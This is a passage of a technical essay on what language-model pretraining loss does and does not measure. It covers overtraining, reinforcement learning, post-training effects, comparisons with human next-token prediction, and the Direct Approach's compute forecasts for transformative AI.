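More pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model's scores rose throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent lower on science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token copy scored about the same as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. The paper calls this "catastrophic overtraining", although the drops in score were small.

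The saved copies came from a single run in which the learning rate shrank over time, so later copies differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, the researchers trained small models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The noise raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining. Even when the fine-tuning learning rate was chosen to suit the new task, longer pretraining eventually led to higher perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and on the new task itself for two of them.

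A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network learns features one at a time, strongest first. In the two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues analyse, learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². It also gives later changes to the parameters something else to damage. Random noise adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise. The feature is therefore worth learning only if σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.1:

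| Strength of the next feature | Error removed by learning it | Error added by the noise | Net change in error after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | −0.1200 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | −0.0200 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | +0.0025 |

Before the noise, the pretraining loss falls with each row of the table. After the noise, the network does worse with three features than with two. This turning point comes earlier when the changes to the parameters are larger.

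The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 or more for the small model, so the larger one may not have reached its turning point. Commercial models can have ratios much higher than 430. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

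Some of the damage comes from the way developers switch to fine-tuning. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the experiment on OLMo-1B with two sets of instruction data and again found that longer pretraining led to worse results. They then replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one:

objective = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

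Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning, after which training continues on the new data alone. With this change, scores held steady or rose as pretraining got longer, and on one of the two datasets the most heavily pretrained copy scored best. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also helped. The fix is partial, since some decline remained when the researchers chose the learning rate for instruction-following alone. It also requires the pretraining data, which people who download a public model often lack. Still, it suggests that the extra pretraining had made the model's knowledge easier to damage, but not worse.

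At more ordinary ratios, scores usually plateau. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models and tracked them through every stage of training. They sampled sixteen answers to each mathematics problem from a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model and graded the most common one. The share correct rose from 8 percent with 20 billion tokens of pretraining to 15 percent with 80 billion, but only to 17 percent with 320 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the scores at every level of pretraining, and those gains also flattened after about 80 billion tokens. Some scores on tests outside mathematics fell after 160 billion.

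Pretraining loss and later performance diverge in similar ways outside language. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports this for models of brain recordings, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) reports it for models of molecules.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming now commonly uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require the model to predict human text. Because developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, it stays the same however much the model improves.

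In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining. A copy trained on only 4 billion tokens went from about 2 percent to about 18 percent on the school mathematics test GSM8K. But some runs from such early copies failed to improve, and the 18 percent comes from the runs that worked. Part of the gain may also come from learning to give answers in the expected format, which the training rewarded. On six tests outside mathematics, reinforcement learning left scores essentially unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

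If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, rather than teaching it anything new, then the base model limits these gains, and pretraining loss might still be informative about that limit. One way to check is to give a model many attempts at each problem and see whether it ever succeeds. Qi and colleagues found that prolonged reinforcement learning increased the share of a model's attempts that were correct but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once in sixteen tries, which fits the idea of a limit. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, this reduction appeared only when supervised fine-tuning came first. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model also increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries.

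The effects of later training are easier to study in chess, because a computer can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves. Whether reinforcement learning does more than strengthen the model's existing preferences therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem, and the base model sets at most a loose limit on later gains.

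### Reasoning at answer time

A model can also do better without further training if it does more computation before answering. When developers measure loss on a page containing "17 × 24 = 408", the model has to predict the answer immediately. If it can write notes first, it may work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each step is easier to predict than the answer was without notes, because the earlier steps are now part of the context. The model's parameters, and therefore its loss, are the same in both cases.

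Taking several answers can also raise a model's score without changing its pretraining loss. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent. Someone still has to identify the right answer, which is easy when a program can check it. Otherwise, the model can give its most common answer. After reinforcement learning, one of Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models got 27.8 percent of its mathematics problems right with a single answer and 34.8 percent by majority vote among sixteen. At least one of the sixteen answers was right on 58.4 percent of the problems.

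When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it presented a chart, reproduced by Lambert, in which o1's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rises with both the compute used in training and the compute used while answering. Lambert adds that complete post-training at the frontier now needs so many resources that it is becoming inaccessible to most researchers, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. If so, developers are devoting a growing share of their resources to a stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure.

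### The loss of a finished model

Recomputing the loss on the same web text after post-training would usually give a misleading measure of capability. Post-training rewards the model for giving one good answer, rather than for matching the whole range of things people might write next, as pretraining does.

Writers finish the sentence about the keys in the kitchen with "table" half the time, and the lowest possible loss on it is 1.5 bits. Suppose a model has reached that loss, and post-training then makes it give "table" 98 percent and "counter" and "floor" 1 percent each. Its loss rises to 3.34 bits, but someone who wants the likeliest word now gets it 98 percent of the time instead of 50. The model knows as much about kitchens as before and is more useful for this purpose, even though its loss has more than doubled.

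Real models narrow their answers in a similar way. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its instruction-tuned version. Each model answered 200 questions ten times each, and a program grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average for the base model and 3.58 for the instruction-tuned model. Some of the lost variety may be only in phrasing, since the grouping relied on wording, but loss on human text penalises less varied phrasing too.

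In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted human responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. Across successive generations of Qwen, the base models improved at this task while the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened. Someone who tracked only the instruction-tuned models' predictions would therefore have underestimated how much the base models had improved.

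The problem also affects comparisons of how much models know. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, tested six pairs of public base and chat models on specialist terms in four academic fields. Perplexity on scientific text agreed well with how much the base models knew, but it was not a reliable guide for the chat models. The correct term's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens was a reliable measure for both kinds of model. Rank ignores the model's confidence, which is what post-training distorts most.

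### Whether a better base still helps

The evidence so far might suggest that pretraining loss has little to do with finished models. In controlled comparisons, though, the relationship survives post-training surprisingly well. Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from many pretrained chess models of four sizes, with 20 million to 680 million parameters, and summarised the results in one formula:

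score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

The score is the share of intermediate-difficulty puzzles the model solves on one attempt. RL compute is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the reference is a fixed amount chosen for comparison. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g. If g were 5 points, using 100 times as much RL compute would add 10 points at the same pretraining loss.

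Pretraining loss ranked the models very well once they had all received the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL). The rank correlation was 0.93 in size at the smallest amount of RL compute considered and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that the model with the lower loss always scored higher. The correlation was weaker for models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. In this setting, more RL made the base model's loss a better guide to the final ranking, even though it moved every score further from what the base model could do.

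Even here, two models with the same loss could improve at different rates, because g varied between models. It was larger for models trained on more text (its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84) and slightly larger for bigger models. The linear relationship also holds only over a limited range, since scores must eventually level off.

The chess models all trained on the same kind of data, and both the loss and the puzzles concerned chess. Language models meet these conditions less often. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They compared 14 checkpoints from a single training run, taken after between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Loss fell as the token count rose, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more training data.

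Results with general text suggest that the kind of pretraining data matters a great deal. Bansal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on competition mathematics. Making their 1-billion-parameter model four times larger raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain stayed about the same. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original 50 billion tokens of pretraining data made the gain much larger. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained only on general web text scored 6 percent on school mathematics after fine-tuning. A model also pretrained on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with 8 billion of general text, scored 21 percent, even though extra mathematical pretraining tended to lower scores on general tests. Loss on general web text could easily have ranked the second model below the first.

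Reinforcement learning may barely work on models below a minimum quality. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models with 70 to 500 million parameters and found that those with a perplexity above about 20 after supervised fine-tuning gained little or nothing from reinforcement learning. All the large gains came from models with lower perplexity. The threshold is specific to those models and texts, and it is based on the loss after fine-tuning, not the pretraining loss.

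Pretraining loss is therefore still a useful measure of a base model, especially for comparing models that learned from the same data and will get the same post-training, but it does not measure the finished system. Two developers could download the same base model, put different amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, and let their systems reason for different lengths of time. The systems would have the same pretraining loss but could differ greatly in ability, which is a problem for measuring takeoff by loss alone.

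## Comparing a model's loss with human prediction

A loss curve shows how much a model has improved, but not how close it is to human level. Forecasters have therefore tried to mark the human loss on the curve, hoping that a model that predicted text as well as people do would be about as capable as they are. This approach has run into problems because human loss is hard to measure and a model that reaches it may not have human abilities.

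### The figure of 0.7 bits

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. Gwern argued that a model learns spelling and grammar early, so its remaining errors increasingly involve cause and effect, common sense and what other people are thinking. The essay estimated that people's loss is about 0.7 bits per character and that models' loss was more than 0.4 bits higher. It argued that a model that could predict the next character of any string as well as a person would have to understand what the person understands, and could replace people in any job that consists of writing.

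Gwern chose the 0.7 by judgment. The essay linked to a collection of published estimates, but a reader later pointed out that 0.7 was not among them. Gwern replied that Shannon's range for English started at 0.6, that another estimate was 0.8, and that experiments tended to underestimate how well people predict text, because they used a narrow range of formal writing and players with little training. Gwern therefore rounded down to 0.7 and thought even 0.6 was possible.

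Rounding down may be right, but 0.6 and 0.8 are estimates of the entropy of English. A person's loss could be well above that entropy. In one of Cover and King's betting experiments, twelve players spent an average of five hours each on 75 characters, and their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, ran Shannon's guessing game with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their upper bound was 1.41 bits per character with about 70 characters of context, and 1.22 when they extended the curve to unlimited context. (These figures use only the order of each player's guesses, so a player who also knew when to be confident could have had a lower loss.)

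Forecasters still used the low figures. In 2021 Barnett extended the trends on eight benchmarks until they reached 0.6 bits per character. He treated this as human level, although he noted that a model that matched the entropy would, strictly speaking, be superhuman. In one version of the calculation, the median date for reaching 0.6 was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024.

### Perplexities of 12 and of 1 to 2

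Two figures for human perplexity also circulated after GPT-3 came out. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised 2024), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues traced both figures to their sources and considered neither reliable.

A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro compared a human perplexity of 12 per word with 20.5 for GPT-3. The two numbers come from different collections of text, but a more serious problem is that the human figure wasn't based on people predicting words. In 2017, Xiaoyu Shen and four colleagues asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). They divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s, fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to the perplexity of the language models they had, and extended the curve far past the best model to estimate human perplexity. A perplexity of 12 is 3.6 bits per word, or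 0.6 to 0.7 bits per character, about half the loss of Cover and King's best player.

The other figure, between 1 and 2, comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and applies to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. OpenAI gave no source for it. The company may have guessed it from how LAMBADA's creators chose the passages, since they kept only those for which two people had independently supplied the right word. This selection makes the figure plausible for LAMBADA but nearly useless for ordinary text.

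From this evidence Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a person. Half of GPT-3's estimated 1.73 nats per token is 0.86, or about 0.28 bits per character. This contradicts the essay's own figure of 0.7 and is below the lowest floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried for web text, 0.38 bits. Gwern calculated that reaching 0.86 would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but called the extrapolation irresponsible. The formula used for that calculation had no floor, and with a floor near 1.69 nats, no amount of compute would be enough.

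By the 0.7 standard, however, GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, because its loss of 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.55 bits per character. The same essay therefore implies both that GPT-3 was far behind people and that it was ahead.

| Figure for people | Bits per character | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Half of GPT-3's loss | 0.28 | Gwern's guess from scattered benchmarks |
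| Perplexity of 12 per word | 0.6 to 0.7 | Curve extended from ratings of sentences |
| 0.7 bits per character | 0.7 | Gwern's judgment from estimates of entropy |
| Guessing game, 683 players | 1.22 to 1.41 | Upper bounds from the order of guesses |
| Betting game, 12 players | 1.29 to 1.90 | Players' own bets |

Every figure that comes from people actually predicting text is above 1.2.

### Guessing the next token

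Comparing a person directly with a language model requires the person's probability for the token that came next, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Nobody can divide 100 percent among that many options at every position. Even 27 options, the number in Cover and King's betting method, are too many for most people. When Ren and colleagues tried the method online, most participants gave up before finishing.

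Shlegeris and colleagues started with an easier task, asking people to guess the single most likely next token. The 60 participants were staff and advisers of their lab, Redwood Research, or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. Each participant guessed the next token in a random passage of web text, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. Of the 18,530 guesses, 29 percent were right. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, a public model with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant.

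Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26 and 32 percent. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the models' lead either. GPT-Neo-125M was 48.1 percent accurate on text from its training data and 48.3 percent accurate on similar held-out text.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result for people predicting speech. They guessed each next word in the transcript of a podcast story and were right 28 percent of the time. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6 percent of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36 percent of the time.

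### Estimating a person's perplexity

Accuracy ignores how confident a predictor is, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed another game to estimate human perplexity. It relies on people finding it much easier to compare two tokens than to assign a probability to one.

Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x, and let y be the token that actually came next. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so dividing them all by h(y) gives numbers that add up to 1/h(y). In other words:

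h(y) = 1 ÷ (sum over all tokens x of h(x)/h(y))

Suppose the text so far is "She left her keys on the kitchen" and the next word is "floor". A person thinks "table" is 4 times as likely as "floor", "counter" is 3 times as likely as "floor", and no other word is possible. The ratios add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the person gave "floor" a probability of one in eight.

With 50,000 tokens, this would still take about 50,000 questions per position, nearly all of them about tokens that add almost nothing to the sum. Importance sampling avoids most of these questions. The researchers draw candidate tokens at random from the predictions of a small language model, GPT-2 small, so likely tokens come up often. The person judges how likely each candidate is relative to the true token, and the researchers divide that ratio by the probability GPT-2 small gave the candidate, to correct for how often it is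 drawn.

| Candidate | Times as likely as "floor", for the person | GPT-2's probability of drawing it | Ratio ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| counter | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| floor | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

Over many draws, the last column averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 8, the same sum as before. A few draws give a rough estimate of this sum. The closer GPT-2's probabilities are to the person's, the less the estimate varies from draw to draw.

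Players saw two tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one, knowing that the other came from a language model, GPT-2. A player who thought GPT-2 imitated people perfectly should have answered 50 percent every time, whatever the player's own probabilities for the tokens were. To prevent this, the researchers set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the player gave the real token, multiplied by GPT-2's probability for that token. Let h be the player's own probabilities and g be GPT-2's. The chance that x is real and y is the decoy is proportional to h(x) × g(y), and the reward is then weighted by g(x). The chance of the opposite case is proportional to h(y) × g(x), and the weight is g(y). Both products contain g(x) × g(y), so GPT-2's probabilities cancel out, and the player's best answer for x is h(x) ÷ (h(x) + h(y)).

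The game had 54 participants, who made 1,640 comparisons on 120 positions in web text. Shlegeris and colleagues tested several small models the same way, rounding the models' answers to the 11 options that people had, from 1 to 99 percent. People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In the original 2022 results, they also did worse than a two-layer model with 14 million parameters.

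### How far to trust the comparison

One bias in the method makes people's loss look lower than it is. If a player thinks a token is likely and GPT-2 gives it a very low probability, that token makes up a large part of the sum but is almost never drawn. The estimated sum is then usually too small, so the player appears to have given the true token more probability than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues tested this on models whose loss they knew, and found that the method could underestimate a loss by up to 0.5 bits per token with about 40 draws per position, whereas the human data had only about ten.

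Other problems make people look worse at prediction than they are. Log loss penalizes overconfidence severely, and some players found the scoring hard to understand, so part of their high perplexity probably reflects poor calibration rather than poor prediction. The players also had only 11 options, so they couldn't give finer answers. But coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity a lot and the players' only a little, which suggests that the players' answers contained little fine detail.

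Tokenization matters more. People predict words, so a player who correctly expects "Presley" is still marked wrong if the next token is "Pres". When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap in accuracy between people and models shrank considerably. This filter also removes many rare names, which models know far better than people, so it is uncertain how much of the change is due to tokenization. In the perplexity game, restricting the analysis to whole words did not change the conclusion.

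Five hours is also very little practice. The Go players whom AI systems beat had trained for years, which nobody has done for token prediction. One of the researchers later wrote that the 2022 results were slightly overstated, but was still confident that people predict much worse than the smallest base models in practical use, which are tiny by current standards, at one or two billion parameters. That seems right, though the evidence is too rough to show which model first matched an ordinary reader.

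### Why better prediction did not mean better writing

People were no better than GPT-2 small at predicting text, although they can easily write a coherent page and it could not. A person and a model with equal loss can therefore differ in ability. Shlegeris and colleagues give two reasons for this.

Prediction rewards breadth of knowledge. Web text is full of product names, football scores, legal boilerplate and the habits of particular websites, and a model that has read billions of words of it knows far more of this than any one person does. This invented example shows how such knowledge can hide a serious weakness:

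| Kind of token | Share of the text | Person's loss in nats | Model's loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 80% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Names, facts and stock phrases | 15% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Words that depend on following the argument | 5% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | | 2.71 | 2.45 |

The model has a lower overall loss than a person, although it is very bad at following an argument. Gwern's claim was about a model that predicts every string as well as a person could, and such a model would have to follow arguments. Loss is an average over strings, so a model can match a person's loss while predicting some strings much worse than a person could.

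Predicting text is also a different task from writing it. A writer needs only one sensible next word, but a predictor must match how often people choose each possible word. Much of what it must learn to do that has no effect on whether the text makes sense.

Conversely, a mistake that ruins a piece of writing may barely affect the loss. Suppose a model gives 1 percent of its probability at each step to tokens that make no sense. Shifting that 1 percent onto the sensible tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, would lower its loss by only 0.01 nats per token. A person would write a 500-token essay without any nonsensical tokens, but the model, sampling from its original probabilities, would produce about five on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of producing none.

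### Lower loss, less human predictions

People read predictable words faster, so researchers can study human prediction without asking anyone for probabilities. Psychologists record how long a reader's eyes stay on each word, or have readers press a key to reveal each new word and time how long they take. They then check how well a model's loss on each word accounts for these reading times.

In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship reversed from about 2022. They tested the Pythia models on reading times for short stories and articles, and separately on reading times for newspaper editorials. As the models' predictions improved, their fit to human readers improved up to a point and then got worse. Shain and colleagues (2024)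 had found the same pattern across model families in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. GPT-2 small explained reading times better than both simple models based on word counts and the much larger GPT-J and GPT-3.

Oh and Linzen argue that larger models fit human readers poorly because of two kinds of superhuman memory. First, models remember far more of what they have read than people do. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while an English-speaking child has typically experienced at most 100 million words by age 12. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model can confidently predict "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. The fit is especially bad on proper names like this one.

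Models also have almost perfect recall of earlier text in their context. If a list of groceries appears thousands of words before someone repeats it, a model can reproduce the list, but a reader will have forgotten most of it. Sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, slow people down a lot but cause models only mild difficulty, perhaps because a model can track several interpretations of a sentence at once. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions fit human readers better.

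The evidence is mostly correlational, as Oh and Linzen acknowledge, and reading time is an indirect measure of what people predict. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) found that model probabilities explain reading effort better than the older method, which asks a group of people to fill in the next word and counts their answers. Part of the reason is that the counts are too coarse to compare two unlikely words. With 41 people, the lowest nonzero probability the method can measure is 1 in 41. So a model can approximate human prediction better than a small group of people can, even though making the model more accurate at predicting text can make the approximation worse.

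If this account is right, models resemble human readers most closely early in training. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler estimated in 2023 that models' predictions fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, roughly 1/7,500 of Llama 3's training data. A model at that stage writes much worse than the people whose reading times it helps predict.

Barnett objected to calling small models superhuman at language modelling based on results like these, because people build language models to write. He compared them to a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it played as well as a person, not when it could predict a player's next muscle movement. He preferred to ask at what perplexity a judge could no longer tell a long stretch of generated text from human writing. A critic replied that if the target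 is whatever people write, people are perfect at the task by definition, and no model could surpass them. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure superhuman ability, but the test can still show how far a model falls short of human writing.

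## Converting loss into a number of samples

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) wanted to estimate how much training compute would be enough for a model that can do human work. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for the research institute Epoch, they turned Barnett's question of when a judge can no longer tell a model's writing from a person's into a calculation now known as the Direct Approach. A scaling law can't give the estimate alone, because the loss approaches the floor without reaching it, so perfect imitation of human writers would take unlimited compute. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore had to decide how close to the floor the loss needs to be.

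Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average number of samples of a model's work that a judge needs to tell it reliably from a human expert's. A sample of text is one token, and a sample of chess could be a single move. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a model from another grandmaster, one game would rarely be enough, because the vast majority of games end sooner. Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that such a model should play about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better.

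### How the judge decides

The judge starts with even odds that a model wrote the text, then reads it one token at a time and updates the odds after each token. The judge stops when the odds reach a chosen threshold in either direction, such as 10 to 1. This is a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945.

This table follows an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write each token. The probabilities are invented.

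| Next token | Model's probability | Person's probability | Odds multiplied by | Odds that a model wrote it | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| committee | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| delved | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 | 3.75 | 1.32 |
| into | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.32 |
| nuances | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 2.71 |

The judge stops at "nuances", where the odds pass 10 to 1. The odds had moved the wrong way at "committee", which is normal. Over a longer text, they fluctuate a good deal before they settle.

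An ideal judge can add logarithms instead of multiplying odds. Each token adds ln(h/m) to the log-odds that a person wrote the text, where h is the person's probability for the token and m is the model's. If a person did write the text, the average amount added per token is the reducible loss, L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the entropy of human text. The judge therefore needs about ln(r) ÷ (L − E) tokens to reach odds of r to 1.

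People are worse judges than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal one but only 1/s as far at each token, where s is the slowdown factor. This gives the formula for the whole method:

tokens needed ≈ s × ln(r) ÷ (L − E)

The formula makes two approximations. First, it leaves out the errors of an ideal judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1. Such a judge is wrong in about one test in eleven, and accounting for this shortens the average test by about 18 percent. Second, L − E is the average movement when a person wrote the text, but when the model wrote it, the average is the KL divergence in the other direction, which can differ. Liu treats the two as equal, reasoning that they should be close when the model is close to human.

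### Liu's calculation

Liu combined the formula with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, under which the reducible loss of a well-proportioned model is about 1070 ÷ C^0.154 nats per token for C operations of training compute. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, which gives a reducible loss of 0.14. With s = 10 and r = 10, a human judge should need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, of GPT-4's text to be 10-to-1 sure that a model wrote it.

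The number of tokens grows as C^0.154, so the compute needed grows as the number of tokens to the power 6.5. A hundred times the compute doubles the number of tokens. The other rows of this table use the same formula.

| Length the model must last | Reducible loss needed, in nats | Compute, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 tokens | 0.14 | 1 |
| 340 tokens | 0.068 | about 90 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.023 | about 100,000 times |
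| 4,600 tokens (a 4,000-word paper) | 0.005 | about 2 billion times |

Liu treated peer review as a Turing test and took the last row as the requirement for an AI scientist. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the larger model would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT and would have to include something else, such as better data or a better architecture. (The $10 million is probably low. Epoch AI, as the institute is now called, used $61 million for the largest training run of 2023, which would make it more than a thousand years.)

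### How much the answer moves

Suppose GPT-4's loss on the kind of text Hoffmann and colleagues used was 1.83 nats, as their scaling law predicts. This table shows how many tokens GPT-4 could write before a judge reached odds of 10 to 1 that the text came from a model, for different loss floors and slowdown factors.

| Slowdown factor | Floor 1.64 | Floor 1.69 | Floor 1.74 | Floor 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
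| 1 (ideal judge) | 12 | 17 | 27 | 64 |
| 10 | 120 | 170 | 270 | 640 |
| 53 | 660 | 900 | 1,400 | 3,400 |
| 290 | 3,600 | 4,900 | 7,800 | 19,000 |

The slowdown factors come from Epoch AI's poll of its own staff, which gave a median of 53.1, with 15 percent of the probability below 9.84 and 15 percent above 290. The loss floors are within the range of published fits. So, depending on the slowdown factor and floor, the same model could pass as human for the length of a tweet or of a short book, and knowing GPT-4's actual loss would not settle which.

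The second input is the k-performance that counts as transformative, enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Barnett and Besiroglu again give a 70 percent interval, from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens. Epoch AI later described the same distribution with an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The distribution is loosely based on the length of a scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens, but its median is about 21,000 tokens, or almost four papers.

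Combining the two ranges with Liu's version of the scaling law gives the training compute needed, in operations:

| Slowdown factor | 3,100 tokens | 21,000 tokens | 142,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^34 | 10^39 | 10^44 |
| 53 | 10^29 | 10^34 | 10^40 |
| 289 | 10^24 | 10^29 | 10^35 |

The corners are 20 orders of magnitude apart, which is a wide spread given that the method's inventors criticised an earlier forecast, based on comparisons with the human brain, for spanning more than 20. The corners are less likely than the middle, but even the middle row and the middle column each cover ten orders of magnitude or more. In the bottom left corner, transformative AI takes less compute than GPT-4 used. Barnett and Besiroglu noticed this problem and adjusted their distribution because such AI had not yet arrived.

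They expected to narrow the range by experiment, and described how to measure s. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time, pressing a key for each word, and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn more for being fast and for being right about 90 percent of the time. Comparing their stopping points with an ideal judge's would give s, and repeating this with other models and texts would show whether s is constant.

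Liu pointed out that the ideal judge's stopping point is hard to calculate because it requires the probability that a person would write an exact passage, and most passages never appear in any corpus. Liu suggested having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known. But the resulting s applies to telling models apart, which may be harder or easier than telling a model from a person.

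### Whether indistinguishable means competent

The first premise is that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert, because a judge could detect any defect in the model's work. This is hard to dispute if the judge is ideal and the imitation is perfect.

But the calculation uses a weaker condition. If s is 10 and a human judge needs a whole paper to reach odds of 10 to 1, an ideal judge reading the same paper would collect 10 × ln(10), or 23 nats, of evidence, which amounts to odds of 10 billion to one. With s at 53, the evidence comes to 122 nats. A paper that passes as human work may contain overwhelming evidence that a model wrote it, even if a human reader misses it. If the reader misses only quirks of style, the premise still holds. But a reader can also miss a wrong step in a proof, or a plausible report of an experiment that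 never took place, and a paper with either of these is not competent work.

Turing tests with human judges show how badly the premise can fail when conversations are short. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed as human more often than GPT-3.5 and several differently prompted versions of GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then said which was the person. They chose ELIZA 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o 21 percent. These results rule out inferring competence from a few hundred tokens of chat, but they don't refute Barnett and Besiroglu, who had trained experts and long texts in mind.

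### Text as a steady source

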